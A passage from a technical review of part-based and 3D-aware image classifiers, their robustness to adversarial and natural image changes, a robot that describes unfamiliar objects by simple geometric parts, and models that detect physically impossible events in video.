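These figures depend on how well the attacks suit ROCK. Its contact rules either hold or fail, so they have no usable gradient, which makes gradient masking a risk. Li, Wang and colleagues therefore designed five adaptive attacks. Four disrupt the segmentation by pushing its cells towards random parts, towards the parts of another image, towards the background, or away from the correct parts. The fifth ignores the contact test and attacks the rest of the score. No single attack was always the strongest, so the researchers report accuracy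 under whichever one lowered it most. An attacker could try all five on each image and keep whichever worked, which would lower accuracy further. AutoAttack combines several methods in this way and did reduce accuracy more.

They also ran attacks that only query the finished system. Two of these, SPSA and NES, estimate a gradient from many slightly altered copies of an image. Under SPSA with changes of four steps, ROCK was right on 60.5% of images in the 10-category set and the ordinary network on 34.7%. RayS, a search method that uses only the final label, reduced ROCK to 22.5% and the ordinary network to 12.2%. ROCK's lead was 26 points under SPSA but only 10 under RayS, which needs no gradient. This suggests that part of the larger lead came from gradients that were hard to estimate.

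Attack images prepared on ordinary networks did less damage to ROCK than to other ordinary networks. An attacker who suspected that the target recognised objects by their parts would prepare the images on a part-based model instead.

### How much the rules contribute

Li, Wang and colleagues added ROCK's differences from an ordinary network one by one. The next table shows accuracy under PGD with changes of one step, after normal training.

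| Model | 10 categories | 125 categories |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| Outlines whole objects | 14.4% | 6.0% |
| Outlines parts, no rules | 19.4% | 8.8% |
| Outlines parts, with rules | 27.5% | 10.7% |
| Outlines parts, with weighted rules (ROCK) | 28.2% | 10.7% |

On the 10 categories, nearly two-fifths of the total gain came from learning to outline whole objects. Part labels added five points and the rules about nine. On the 125 categories, part labels helped most. The rules account for somewhat more than a third of the gain in both cases, but their share is the least certain because only the rules block the gradient. They also lower clean accuracy, which fell on the 10 categories from 84.8% with part outlining alone to 81.1% with the rules added.

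A further experiment suggests that the parts may not need to mean anything to a person. To avoid the cost of labelling, Li, Wang and colleagues used software that divides objects into regions without human labels or names. It failed on many categories, including snakes, where some regions weren't on the animal, so they kept the 45 categories whose regions looked reasonable. Since the regions had no names to use in writing rules, they turned any contact between regions that occurred in at least 90% of a category's images into a rule. ROCK trained on these regions correctly classified 19.6% of images under attack, close to the 22.6% it reached with real part labels and far above the 8.0% of the best ordinary network. Its clean accuracy was 61.0%, down from 69.1% with real labels. ROCK therefore keeps much of its robustness without named parts, though a system needs them to explain itself in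 words.

The part labels made ROCK rely more on shape. The researchers gave photographs of people the texture of a dog and had each model classify them as "person" or "dog". The ordinary network chose "person" for 22.8% of them and ROCK for 45.9%. People usually go by shape, so ROCK's choices were closer to theirs, but it still chose "dog" more often than not.

### Part masks and a small classifier

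Sitawarin, Pongmala and colleagues (2022) developed a similar system without hand-written rules at about the same time, in *Part-Based Models Improve Adversarial Robustness*. A segmentation network outlines the parts, and a tiny neural network computes the label from the outlines. The two networks train together on part and category labels. Since every step has a gradient, an ordinary attack can run through the whole system, so the robustness result is less open to the doubts about ROCK.

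However, training both networks together can weaken the explanation by causing leakage in the part outlines, as it does in the concept scores of a bird classifier.

*Part-Based Models Improve Adversarial Robustness* reports that part models were more accurate and more robust than ResNet-50, a widely used ordinary network, on all three datasets tested. Their accuracy on clean images was up to 15 percentage points higher at the same level of robustness. The published version also reports a gain of more than 10 points in accuracy under attack when clean accuracy was equal. The part models relied less on texture and coped better with blurred or noisy images and with false cues in the training set.

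Sitawarin and colleagues present parts in their slides as an alternative to "more data". The best robust accuracy they cite had risen from 64.25% with one million generated training images to 70.69% with 50 million, so further gains were requiring many more images. A part label gives the network more information about an image it already has. If this extra information is why part models do well, their advantage should shrink when ordinary labelled images are plentiful.

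### A retest on a thousand categories

The early tests could not settle this, because few images had part labels. In one of its datasets, Sitawarin's group classified only 11 broad classes of objects. *PartImageNet++*, which first appeared in 2024, removed that limit by adding part labels for all 1,000 ImageNet categories. The extended version, *PartImageNet++ Dataset* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), criticises earlier part models because they had been tested only on small, nonstandard datasets. It shares two authors with the ROCK paper and says that ROCK's robustness may have been overestimated because of the step without a gradient.

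Labelling took 50 people about 8,000 hours. They outlined parts in 91,000 images, at about five minutes per image, and the researchers reused existing labels for another 9,000. At that rate, labelling all 1.3 million ImageNet training images would take more than 100,000 hours. Li, Liu and colleagues instead trained a network on the labelled images and used it to outline parts in the rest. Choosing which parts to label was also difficult. The team took lists from the Wikidata knowledge base where it could and otherwise asked volunteers which parts mattered to them. A flatworm has no obvious parts, so the team counted the whole animal as one.

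Their own classifier, MPM, is an ordinary ResNet-50 with small extra layers attached during training. These layers have to outline the parts from the network's internal features, which pushes the network to represent parts. The researchers remove the extra layers after training, so the finished classifier goes from pixels to a label with no readable parts in between. This means it is no longer a concept-based system and can't explain its answers by naming parts.

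The next table shows accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack. All the models had adversarial training with changes of four steps.

| Model | Clean | Attacked, 4 steps | Attacked, 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 67.1% | 38.1% | 12.6% |
| Part outlines, then a small classifier | 67.3% | 38.7% | 13.0% |
| MPM | 67.8% | 39.1% | 13.6% |
| MPM, outlines of whole objects only | 67.5% | 37.3% | – |
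| MPM, hand-drawn part labels only | 65.5% | 33.0% | 9.4% |

The second row is the design of Sitawarin and colleagues. It gained more than 10 points on small datasets but only 0.6 here, despite having more than twice as many parameters as the ordinary network. The two results aren't strictly comparable, since the categories and attack sizes differ, but the smaller gain fits the view that part labels mainly make up for a shortage of training images. MPM gained only one point, and with 10,000 test images, chance alone can shift an accuracy near 39% by about a point in either direction.

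MPM was more accurate than the ordinary network against attacks it was not trained on, in which the change to the image is measured in other ways. Its accuracy averaged 20.8% over four kinds of attack, compared with 19.3% for the ordinary network. Changes to the training procedure unrelated to parts had already made the ordinary network 2.2 points better than the best earlier model of the same type. This was a larger gain than the 1.5 points from MPM, which required 8,000 hours of labelling.

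The last two rows show where the part labels matter. Outlines of whole objects produced nearly half of MPM's average gain across three kinds of attack, but lowered accuracy against the four-step attack in the table. Training on the hand-drawn part labels alone made the network worse than using no part labels. The researchers suspect that it learned the labelled images too closely. The part labels helped only after a second network extended them to all the training images.

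MPM scored higher than the earlier systems. On ROCK's 125 categories, it scored 70.0% on clean images and 18.9% under attack at eight steps, compared with 54.5% and 17.3% for ROCK. On the 11 broad groups, MPM scored 91.4% and 43.7%, compared with 85.6% and 39.4% for the model by Sitawarin and colleagues. Li, Liu and colleagues advise caution because MPM's training data was different and much larger. ROCK came within two points of MPM under the strongest attack, which is striking unless ROCK's figure is inflated.

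The study also tested Biederman's idea more directly, by comparing the models' mistakes on distorted images with people's. It measured error consistency, which is zero when a model and a person share mistakes only as often as chance predicts. Adding part labels to the ordinary network's training raised error consistency only slightly, from 0.195 to 0.204. Adversarial training without part labels raised it to 0.252, and combining the two raised it to 0.261.

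### A 3D volume for each class

Part outlines are flat and change when the camera moves. For example, a car's headlights are visible from the front but not from behind. 3D-aware classifiers handle this by linking image features to places on a 3D shape.

The CAVE classifier (Concept Aware Volumes for Explanations) is one of them. It is unrelated to the CAVE benchmark, a test set of everyday anomalies covered in a later section. *Escaping Plato's Cave* (2025) introduced the classifier, and *Interpretable 3D Neural Object Volumes for Robust Conceptual Reasoning* (Pham, Jesslen and colleagues, 2026) describes the published version. One of the senior authors is Jonas Fischer, whose group also developed the Concept Foundation Model discussed with the bird classifiers. CAVE extends an earlier classifier called NOVUM and works in four steps.

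The first step represents each object class, such as cars or bicycles, with a simple solid that only roughly matches its shape. The solid is a cuboid in the 2025 version and an ellipsoid in the published one. Each of the many points on its surface stores a list of numbers, called features, that describes what the object looks like there.

Next, the system learns these features from photographs taken from many sides. Given the pose, meaning the direction from which a photograph shows the object, it can work out which point on the solid each image patch shows. The image network learns to give a car's left headlight nearly the same features from every angle, and to make them different from those of the car's other points, other classes and the background. The system can then compare each patch of a new photograph with all the points. It can match a headlight wherever it appears in the picture,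 so the classifier doesn't have to determine the pose first.

Because a solid with hundreds of points is too detailed for a person to inspect, CAVE's third step summarises the features on each solid as a small number of concepts. A concept typically covers a region of similar appearance, such as the area around the wheels. Each concept has a location on the object but no name, so a user sees a coloured region and has to judge what it represents.

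The last step computes the label from the concepts. In simplified form, the score for class $y$ is

$$s_y = \sum_i \max_d \; f_i \cdot h_{y,d},$$

where $f_i$ holds the features of image patch $i$ and $h_{y,d}$ those of concept $d$ in class $y$. Each patch contributes its best match, and the class with the highest total wins.

A photograph of a car half hidden by a bush shows how this helps. The numbers are invented.

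| Patch | Best match in "car" | Best match in "bus" |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Door | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Window | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Bush | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Bush | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Score** | **2.6** | **1.9** |

The bush adds the same small amount to both classes' scores, so the visible patches determine the answer. The explanation is part of the computation because each score is a sum of concept matches.

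Because the formula treats every patch separately, it ignores how the patches are arranged, and a picture with the wheels above the windows would get about the same score. The geometry is used during training, to teach the network which patches in different photographs show the same place. Biederman's theory also requires the arrangement of the parts, which distinguishes the mug from the bucket.

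### Checking where the concepts are

A CAVE concept is well grounded if it responds to the same part of the object in every photograph. The usual test measures how well a concept is localised by comparing its heatmap with parts that people have outlined. To draw these heatmaps, the researchers adapted a method for tracing scores back to pixels so that it takes the volumes into account.

The published version adds 3D Consistency, a measure that needs no outlined parts. It projects each heatmap onto an accurate 3D model of the object, known as a mesh, and compares the results across photographs. If a concept highlights the left headlight in a front view, it should cover the same patch of the mesh in a side view. If it highlights the rear wheel instead, the concept is inconsistent, even if both photographs are labelled correctly. Very different concept methods can be compared on the same mesh,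 but someone has to supply a mesh that fits the object in each test image.

*Escaping Plato's Cave* compared CAVE with other concept-based methods and found that CAVE's concepts were well grounded and consistent across images. The paper also reports that they stayed consistent and meaningful under several kinds of natural change. As with the bird classifiers' heatmaps, a "wheel" concept in the right place might still rely partly on the rest of the car. Covering everything but the wheel would test this.

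### Robust to what?

CAVE's robustness claims concern out-of-distribution images, such as those where the object is partly hidden. The paper's first version claimed "superior robustness" over other concept-based methods. The published abstract makes the weaker claim that CAVE's classification performance is "competitive". Accuracy under natural change remains a central result, and the paper plots it against how well the concepts are localised to show that a classifier can do well on both.

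*Escaping Plato's Cave* contains no adversarial test and does not claim resistance to attackers in its published abstract. A bush in front of an object hides some patches and leaves the others unchanged, but an attacker can change every patch slightly, and one network computes the features of them all. The sum that helps CAVE recognise the partly hidden object would then add up many small errors in favour of the wrong class. Testing this would be easier than it was for ROCK, because the matching score has a usable gradient and PGD could therefore attack the image network and the concepts together without a special workaround.

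ROCK and MPM were tested in both ways, and their gains under natural change were small. On images with noise, blur, bad weather and similar damage, ROCK averaged 40.4% and the ordinary network with the same layers 38.2%. Adversarial training, which protects against attackers, lowered these averages to 30.6% and 29.1%. For MPM, part labels raised the average on such images from 34.9% to 36.4% after adversarial training.

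As with the part models, CAVE's gain could come from geometry or from extra annotation. The first version needed pose labels for its training images, which an ordinary classifier doesn't receive. The poster *CAVE* reports that the current version needs no true poses during training. That makes extra annotation a less likely explanation for its results, although the system still needs a source of approximate poses. One useful test would train an ordinary network to predict pose as well as class, giving it the same information without a volume. Another would keep the volume but assign image patches to its points at random. If accuracy on hidden objects stayed the same in the second test, the classifier's robustness would not come from the 3D shape.

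## A robot that describes unfamiliar objects by their geometry

The part-based classifiers in the previous section choose from a fixed list of categories, so they cannot correctly classify an object outside it. Schneider, Krause and colleagues at Tufts University and the Austrian Institute of Technology built a system for such objects, which they present in *Generating Human-Understandable Descriptions of Novel Objects for Verbal Interactions with Edge-Based Robots* (2026). They wanted a robot with little computing power and a weak connection to tell a person in another room what it has found. The system describes an unfamiliar object as an arrangement of up to three simple solids, for example "a long rod with a disk at the bottom". It then rebuilds the object from this description and measures how well the result fits the sensor data.

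### Eight numbers for each part

Each part is a superellipsoid, a solid that can vary smoothly between a ball, a box and a cylinder. Its surface consists of the points $(x, y, z)$ for which

$$\left(\left|\frac{x-x_0}{a_x}\right|^{\frac{2}{\epsilon_2}} + \left|\frac{y-y_0}{a_y}\right|^{\frac{2}{\epsilon_2}}\right)^{\frac{\epsilon_2}{\epsilon_1}} + \left|\frac{z-z_0}{a_z}\right|^{\frac{2}{\epsilon_1}} = 1.$$

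The centre of the part is at $(x_0, y_0, z_0)$, and $a_x$, $a_y$ and $a_z$ are half its length in each direction. The exponent $\epsilon_2$ sets the shape of a horizontal slice, which is an ellipse at 1 and close to a rectangle near 0. The exponent $\epsilon_1$ does the same for the vertical profile. A cylinder therefore has $\epsilon_2 = 1$ and $\epsilon_1$ close to 0. With $\epsilon_1 = 0.1$, a part is still 99% of its full width nine-tenths of the way from its centre to its top, where an ellipsoid would have narrowed to 44%.

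The robot describes each part of an object with three coordinates, three half-lengths and two exponents, so an object with three parts takes 24 numbers, or 96 bytes at four bytes each. CLIP's encoding of an image takes 2,048 bytes, and compressed images of the objects in the user study took about 12,600. A robot that wrote its own sentence would send even less, since the sentence about the rod and disk has 69 characters. But the language models that Schneider and colleagues considered for use on the robot have at least a billion parameters, compared with 6.3 million for their network. The operator's computer can also draw the object from the 24 numbers.

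None of the eight numbers describes a rotation, so a part can stand upright or lie flat but cannot lean. *Instruction-Based Self-Supervised Online Training of the Perceptual Subsystem*, by Schneider, Krause and colleagues, describes a companion system from the same group that adds two angles per part.

### From a depth image to a sentence

The input is a depth image, in which each pixel records a distance instead of a colour. A small neural network, the structural encoder, converts it into the 24 numbers. Schneider and colleagues trained the encoder on about 55,000 computer-generated objects. Software built these objects from known parameters, so nobody had to annotate them and every training label is exact, unlike the crowdworkers' labels for the bird photographs. The encoder is not trained to predict a category, so its numbers cannot carry hidden information about one. The main risk is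 that real depth images differ from generated ones.

The following example uses invented numbers and the companion system's rules. The object is scaled to fit a cube that runs from −1 to 1 in each direction, with $z$ pointing up.

| | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 0, 0, 0.1 | 0, 0, −0.9 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Half-lengths | 0.15, 0.15, 0.9 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Exponents $\epsilon_1$, $\epsilon_2$ | 0.1, 1 | 0.1, 1 | 0, 0 |
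| **Predicates** | Rod, long | Disk, at the bottom | None |

A predicate is a statement that is either true or false of a part. Both parts have a round cross-section and the exponents of a cylinder. The first counts as a rod because its half-height is at least twice its half-width, and as long because that ratio exceeds 2.5. The second is a disk because its half-width is at least twice its half-height, and it is at the bottom because its centre is lower than the first part's. The third column is empty, so the object has two parts. Other rules define blocks, plates, spheres and capsules, and anything that matches none of the rules is called a "part".

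Fixed templates can turn these predicates into a sentence, but the robot demonstration used a language model, Llama 3. An operator sent a Boston Dynamics Spot robot to a conference room and asked what it saw. Spot reported an unknown object that was a long rod with a disk at the bottom, then picked it up and brought it back. The object was a 3D-printed copy of a mechanical part from a robotics competition. The demonstration shows that the whole process can work on a real robot, but it involved only one object, so it doesn't show how often the process succeeds.

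### How the robot decides that an object is unknown

The robot first groups the depth sensor's points into clusters that should each correspond to one object. YOLOv5, a widely used object detector, then looks for the categories it was trained to detect. If the detector doesn't recognise a cluster, the robot labels the object unknown and runs the encoder.

According to Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *FindMeIfYouCan*, a detector can fail on an unfamiliar object by missing it or by mistaking it for something it was trained to recognize. Missing it does no harm here, because the cluster comes from the depth sensor and the robot will describe it anyway. This is a strength of the design, since a detector trained on street scenes found nothing in up to 59% of the images in one standard test of unfamiliar objects.

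A wrong label is more serious. If YOLOv5 labels an unfamiliar tool as a toothbrush, the robot never runs the encoder, and the operator hears a false name without a geometric description to check it against. Montoya and colleagues, who tested a later YOLO model among others, found that this happens more often with objects that resemble a known category, such as a fox shown to a detector trained on dogs. A stricter confidence threshold would help only partly, because high-confidence detections can also be wrong, according to *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (2025). The encoder needs only about 0.04 seconds per image on a laptop processor, so the robot could run it on every object and flag any name that doesn't fit the shape.

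### Rebuilding the object to check the description

To check the 24 numbers, the system samples points from the surfaces they define and compares them with the points that the sensor recorded. The measure is the Chamfer distance. For each rebuilt point it takes the distance to the nearest observed point, and for each observed point the distance to the nearest rebuilt one, then averages:

$$d = \frac12\left(\frac1K\sum_{u \in C_M}\min_{v \in C_I}\|u-v\| + \frac1L\sum_{v \in C_I}\min_{u \in C_M}\|v-u\|\right).$$

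$C_M$ is the set of $K$ rebuilt points and $C_I$ is the set of $L$ observed points. The first sum grows if the description includes a part the object doesn't have, and the second grows if it leaves out a part the object does have. When $d$ is too large, the system can withhold the description.

Schneider and colleagues trained the companion system's encoder only on single cylinders and then showed the system a tennis-ball launcher made of two. The system described a long horizontal rod but reported low confidence in that description. After training on pairs of cylinders, which took less than 20 minutes on a laptop, it described both parts correctly.

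Because $d$ is an average, a missing part may raise it only slightly. Suppose the encoder finds the rod in the example but misses the disk, whose points make up a quarter of those observed and lie 0.25 from the rod on average. If everything else fits perfectly, the first average is zero and the second is about 0.06, so $d$ is about 0.03. For four objects that the companion system described well, the distances ranged from 0.029 to 0.076. A threshold low enough to catch the missing disk would have rejected three of those four descriptions. Using the largest single distance instead would make the missing disk easier to detect, but one faulty sensor reading could then trigger a false alarm.

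In *SuperFlex*, Tavernini, Fedele and colleagues (2026) found a related weakness when networks learn from this distance. The distance favours overly rounded parts, because rounding a sharp edge moves few points, and only slightly. A description of a block as a cylinder could therefore pass the check. A single depth image also shows only the near side of an object, while the formula samples the whole surface of the rebuilt object. Even a perfect description has a distance above zero unless the system leaves out the hidden surface.

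These difficulties make the choice of threshold important, but Schneider and colleagues don't give the newer system's threshold or report how often a high distance coincides with a bad description. They also say that users don't yet see the reliability score.

### What the user study measured

Schneider and colleagues tested online whether people could identify objects from the descriptions. Each matching task in the table below had eight questions with four possible answers, so guessing would give 25%. The tasks in the first three rows used copies of mechanical parts and everyday items such as a toy drill, and the task in the last row used computer-generated objects.

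| Task | Participants | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Match the system's text to a photograph | 100 | 88% |
| Match GPT-4o's text to a photograph | 50 | 79.75% |
| Match the system's drawing and a photograph | 100 | 97% |
| Match the system's text to its drawing | 100 | 92.4% |

The same 100 people did all the tasks except the one with GPT-4o, for which the researchers recruited a separate group of similar age, sex and ethnicity. GPT-4o's text led to fewer correct answers, although the researchers had expected it to set an upper limit.

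The difference between the two texts was statistically significant ($p < 0.001$), but the test treated the participants as the sample. The result suggests that other people would respond similarly to the same 16 descriptions, but it provides little evidence about other objects. The system's text did better on four of the eight objects and GPT-4o's on three. The remaining object, a small gear, was the hardest with either text. GPT-4o had used the word "cone" for it, and apparently 73% of the people who read that description chose the wrong object. If so, people who read GPT-4o's descriptions of the other seven objects chose correctly about 87% of the time on average, and the gear alone lowered GPT-4o's overall score by more than seven percentage points.

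The researchers also told GPT-4o to describe parts and their positions without naming the object, because it otherwise wrote "power drill". This rule is sensible for simulating unfamiliar objects, which have no name, but reading that name would have made the choice among four photographs easy. The study therefore compares two ways of describing shapes, and doesn't show which system would be more useful to someone who needs a drill. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may describe shapes better.

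Choosing among four photographs is also easier than judging a description. A description can be wrong about one part and still lead people to the right photograph if the other three objects look different enough. As in the driver studies with CW-Net, participants were not asked to detect bad explanations. A useful follow-up would include some faulty descriptions, with and without the reliability score, and measure how often people reject them.

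The drawings did best, probably because they keep information that is lost in words. A rod six times as long as it is wide and one three times as long are both "long", but they look different in a drawing. Some words also didn't suit the object, such as "rod" for a drill's handle. Spatial terms confused some participants too. In one question about matching texts to drawings, only 68% chose the intended drawing, while others picked one with the right shapes in the wrong arrangement. When participants compared ways of ordering the parts, 46.6% of their answers favoured starting with the part nearest the centre, compared with 37.2% for starting with the largest.

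### Objects that three parts cannot describe

A chair with four legs, a seat and a back already has six parts, so the system has to simplify it. Other methods use more parts. *SuperDec* by Fedele, Sun and colleagues (2025) allows up to 16 superquadrics, a family of shapes that includes superellipsoids, and uses between five and six per object on average. More parts would not solve every problem, because a single rigid part cannot bend, taper or be hollow. The handle of a mug needs several straight pieces, and the mug itself becomes a solid cylinder. Tavernini and colleagues add bending and tapering, which takes eight more numbers per part.

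The encoder's accuracy also depends on where the object appears in the depth image. Schneider and colleagues attribute this to their assumption that an object has a central part to which the others attach. Shifting the object's position made the results more stable but did not remove the cause. Sensor noise and objects that hide each other also remain problems.

The main missing evidence is a large test on novel objects, which the researchers considered beyond the scope of their paper. Such a test is feasible, since Fedele and colleagues evaluated *SuperDec* on categories missing from its training data. Its average Chamfer distance rose by only about 9%, but that test used points sampled from complete computer-made models, which are easier to describe than the single view a robot gets.

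### Could an attacker get past the check?

Schneider and colleagues report no adversarial test. The encoder ignores colour and texture, so a printed sticker should have little effect on it. YOLOv5 works on ordinary images, so it remains vulnerable to such stickers. If a sticker made YOLOv5 report a known object, the system would bypass both the encoder and the reliability check.

The Chamfer distance would make it harder to attack the system by altering the depth image. Suppose tiny changes to the depth values make the encoder describe a rod as a ball. The observed points have hardly moved and still form a rod, so the rebuilt ball fits them badly and the Chamfer distance rises. Unlike CLIP in the Multi-Shield defence, the Chamfer distance is a fixed formula with no trained network to fool.

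An adaptive attacker would look for the most misleading description that still fits the points well enough to pass. The attacker might remove a small disk, or push a ratio across the limit between a rod and a long rod. The possible damage depends on the threshold, so an evaluation would have to report the worst false description that passes at each threshold.

### Checking a description against the scene

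A description such as "a rod with a disk at the bottom" implies that surfaces exist at particular places. A depth sensor can measure whether they do, so the grounding of every new description can be checked automatically. Checking a bird classifier's "white belly" in the same way requires a person or another trained model.

A vision-language model may write a fluent caption saying that a worn plumbing tool is lying beside a cup when there is no cup. *HaloProbe* (2026) describes a small network trained to classify each mention of an object as correct or invented, using signals from inside and outside the captioning model. This can be useful, but the network also makes mistakes, and the caption does not specify where the cup's surface should be.

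The geometric check can't confirm other details a caption might include, such as what an object is for, what it is made of or whether it is hot. It also covers only the 24 numbers, not the words. With fixed rules and templates, anyone can retrace the step from numbers to words, but if Llama 3 writes the sentence, it could add or omit a part. The system would then also need to compare the finished sentence with the predicates.

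The same check also works with a large vision-language model instead of the small encoder. The model could name an object and give the position and shape of its parts, and the robot could then test that geometry. The operator would hear "power drill" as an unverified guess, along with a description of the object's shape that the sensor had confirmed.

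## Detecting physically impossible events in video

The robot in the previous section checks its description against a single depth image. A system that watches video can also check whether each frame plausibly follows from the earlier ones. If a ball rolls behind a screen and never comes out, every frame looks normal, but the sequence breaks a rule of everyday physics.

### A test from infant research

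Psychologists have long studied what babies expect objects to do by showing them two similar events, one possible and one impossible, and measuring how long they look at each. A longer look at the impossible event suggests that the baby expected something else. By two and a half months, infants look longer at an object that seems to jump from one screen to another than at one that moves there continuously, according to *Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology* (Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues, 2022).

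Researchers apply the same violation-of-expectation test to computer models, with a measure of surprise in place of looking time. Most tests cover permanence (objects don't appear or vanish without cause), continuity (they move along connected paths) and solidity (they don't pass through each other). For a model that predicts probabilities, the surprise at frame $x_t$ is the negative logarithm of that frame's probability given all the earlier frames:

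$$s_t = -\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

An observation that the model was certain of has a surprise of zero, and the value grows as the observation becomes less probable.

Suppose a ball rolls behind a screen and should come out on the other side, but doesn't. The screen then comes down, and there is no ball behind it. The model includes three possibilities, and its detector misses a visible ball in 1% of frames. These numbers are invented for the example.

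| | Ball came out | Ball stopped behind the screen | Ball vanished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief when the ball is due | 98% | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Chance of detecting no ball | 1% | 100% | 100% |
| Belief after several frames without a ball | <0.1% | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| Chance of detecting no ball, screen down | 1% | 1% | 100% |
| Belief after two more frames without a ball | <0.1% | 2% | 98% |

In the first frame without the ball, the probability of detecting nothing is 0.98 × 0.01 + 0.0199 + 0.0001, or about 0.03, so the surprise is 3.5 (using natural logarithms). If the ball had appeared on time, the surprise would have been 0.03. The most probable explanation then becomes that the ball has stopped behind the screen. When the screen comes down, the probability of detecting nothing is 0.995 × 0.01 + 0.005, or about 0.015, and the surprise rises to 4.2. One frame later, the model gives a 98% probability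 that the ball has vanished.

A ball that merely stops behind the screen is physically possible but also causes a surprise of 3.5, because surprise measures how improbable an event is, not whether it breaks a physical law. Researchers therefore compare each impossible video with a closely matched possible one. Video from a car's camera has no matched version for comparison, so a good test score doesn't mean that the model could raise reliable alarms in a car.

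### ADEPT tracks coarse objects with a physics engine

*Modeling Expectation Violation in Intuitive Physics with Coarse Probabilistic Object Representations* (Smith, Mei and colleagues, 2019) presents a model called ADEPT. A neural network outlines the objects in each frame and estimates their size, position, velocity and rotation. ADEPT treats screens as thin slabs and everything else as ellipsoids, so a toy rabbit and a bowling pin get the same basic shape. This helps it track unfamiliar objects, but it loses information about which object is which.

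ADEPT keeps many guesses about the scene, called particles, each of which lists all the objects, including hidden ones. For every new frame, a standard physics engine called Bullet moves the objects in each particle forward with some randomness. ADEPT compares the predicted outlines with those found in the image, gives more weight to the particles that fit and drops the others. It uses the average fit as the probability in the formula for surprise. A reviewer notes in a summary published by NeurIPS (2019) that the physics engine is not learned.

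An ordinary simulator never makes an object vanish, so if an object in the video vanished, no particle would fit and the tracking would fail. Smith and colleagues therefore let simulated objects appear, vanish or change velocity with very low probability.

ADEPT's perception was trained on 1,000 videos of objects moving without collisions or violations. The test set has 1,512 videos based on infant experiments, with objects that were not in the training set. Each score is the percentage of pairs in which the impossible video produced more surprise than its control, so random guessing would score 50%. The table compares ADEPT with the best of three networks that predict images without representing objects explicitly.

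| Scenario | ADEPT | Best other network |
|---|---|---|
| Object appears from nowhere | 77% | 63% |
| Object vanishes behind a screen | 83% | 52% |
| Screen rotates through an object, then back | 73% | 84% |
| Screen rotates through an object | 79% | 81% |
| Object jumps unseen between two screens | 79% | 77% |
| Object crosses the gap, but a second one appears at the end | 80% | 82% |
| Object passes behind a screen too quickly | 76% | 60% |
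| Object gets past a solid wall | 68% | 52% |

ADEPT averaged 79%, compared with 63% for the best single rival, and was the only model above chance in every scenario. But in half of the scenarios, at least one network that doesn't represent objects did about as well or better. Smith and colleagues also asked 60 people to rate their surprise at 64 of the videos. ADEPT came close to human performance in six scenarios, but not in those with the solid wall or the object that appears from nowhere.

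### PLATO learns how objects move

PLATO, by Piloto and colleagues at DeepMind, has no physics engine. It represents each object by 16 numbers and learns to predict how they will change, based on the object's past and its interactions with other objects. Its surprise is the squared difference between the predicted and the actual pixels, added up over the video. This is closely related to the earlier formula. If prediction errors follow a bell curve with a fixed width $\sigma$, and $\hat x_t$ is the predicted frame, then

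$$-\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{\|x_t - \hat x_t\|^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant}.$$

The test videos have unusually strict controls. In one physically possible video, a ball rolls behind two pillars and is visible in the gap between them. In another, there is no ball. Piloto and colleagues cut both videos at moments when they look identical and swapped the pieces. In one of the resulting videos, the ball disappears behind the first pillar and emerges from behind the second without crossing the gap. Every frame, and every pair of neighbouring frames, also occurs in a possible video, so a model can detect the violation only by remembering what happened earlier.

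Each concept had 5,000 sets of such videos. The comparison network represents the whole scene with one list of 128 numbers, the same total that PLATO uses for eight objects.

| Concept | PLATO | Without separate objects |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity | 89% | 71% |
| Direction of motion (inertia) | 73% | 69% |
| Permanence | 68% | 51% |
| Solidity | 72% | 50% |
| Unchanging properties, such as shape | 66% | 49% |

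Without separate object representations, the result for inertia varied too much between training runs to be reliably above chance. Representing objects separately clearly helped, but PLATO was also given the true outline of every object and the correct match between objects from frame to frame. This information doesn't explain the scores by itself, since PLATO showed no effect before its dynamics network was trained, but the test does leave out much of the work of perception.

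PLATO also did well on three of ADEPT's scenarios without further training. It scored 97% when the screen rotated through an object and back, 79% on the shorter version and 77% with the solid wall. ADEPT scored 73%, 79% and 68%, but it had to find the objects itself, while PLATO was given their true outlines. Having those outlines makes some errors less likely, such as a documented case in which ADEPT misclassified a screen as only partly rotated and so predicted that the object still fitted underneath.

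Piloto and colleagues report that 50,000 short videos, or 28 hours of viewing, were enough to train the motion-predicting network for robust results. They varied the training data only for this network. In preliminary experiments with training videos more like the test videos, representing a scene as separate objects made much less difference. They suspect that this representation mainly helps a model apply what it has learned to new events.

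### Physical knowledge in a still scene

Physical knowledge can also improve the interpretation of a single image. A network might place a bowl slightly above a table, although bowls usually rest on tables. Gothoskar, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2021), in *3DP3*, describe a system from MIT that corrects such errors by inferring the objects' positions and contacts together. It learns each object's shape from a few depth images, five in their example. To interpret a new scene, it proposes an arrangement, renders the depth image that this arrangement would produce and compares it with the real one:

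$$p(\text{scene} \mid \text{image}) \propto p(\text{scene})\; p(\text{image} \mid \text{scene}).$$

The first factor on the right includes the assumption that objects often lie flat on one another. In 3DP3, the gap between an object and the surface it touches is assumed to be close to zero, with a standard deviation of 1 cm. A free object can be at any height. In a scene 2 metres high, a bowl exactly on the table has a probability density of about 0.4 per centimetre if it is in contact, compared with 0.005 if it is free. Considering height alone, this favours contact by a factor of about 80.

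Clear evidence can outweigh this preference. If someone is holding the bowl in the air, many depth pixels will not match a bowl on the table. If each mismatch made that arrangement ten times less likely, two would be enough to overcome the factor of 80. The contact rule therefore matters most when little of the object is visible. This fits the results reported in *New Artificial Intelligence System Enables Machines That See the World* (Zewe, 2021), where 3DP3 estimated positions more accurately than deep-learning systems in nearly all cases and did far better when objects partly hid each other. Vikash Mansinghka, the senior researcher, said the method was still far from fast and robust enough for difficult real-time tasks.

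3DP3 uses physics to find the most plausible arrangement of objects, not to flag impossible ones. If a bowl floated, the system could represent it as a free object without reporting a problem.

### Learning similar expectations from ordinary video

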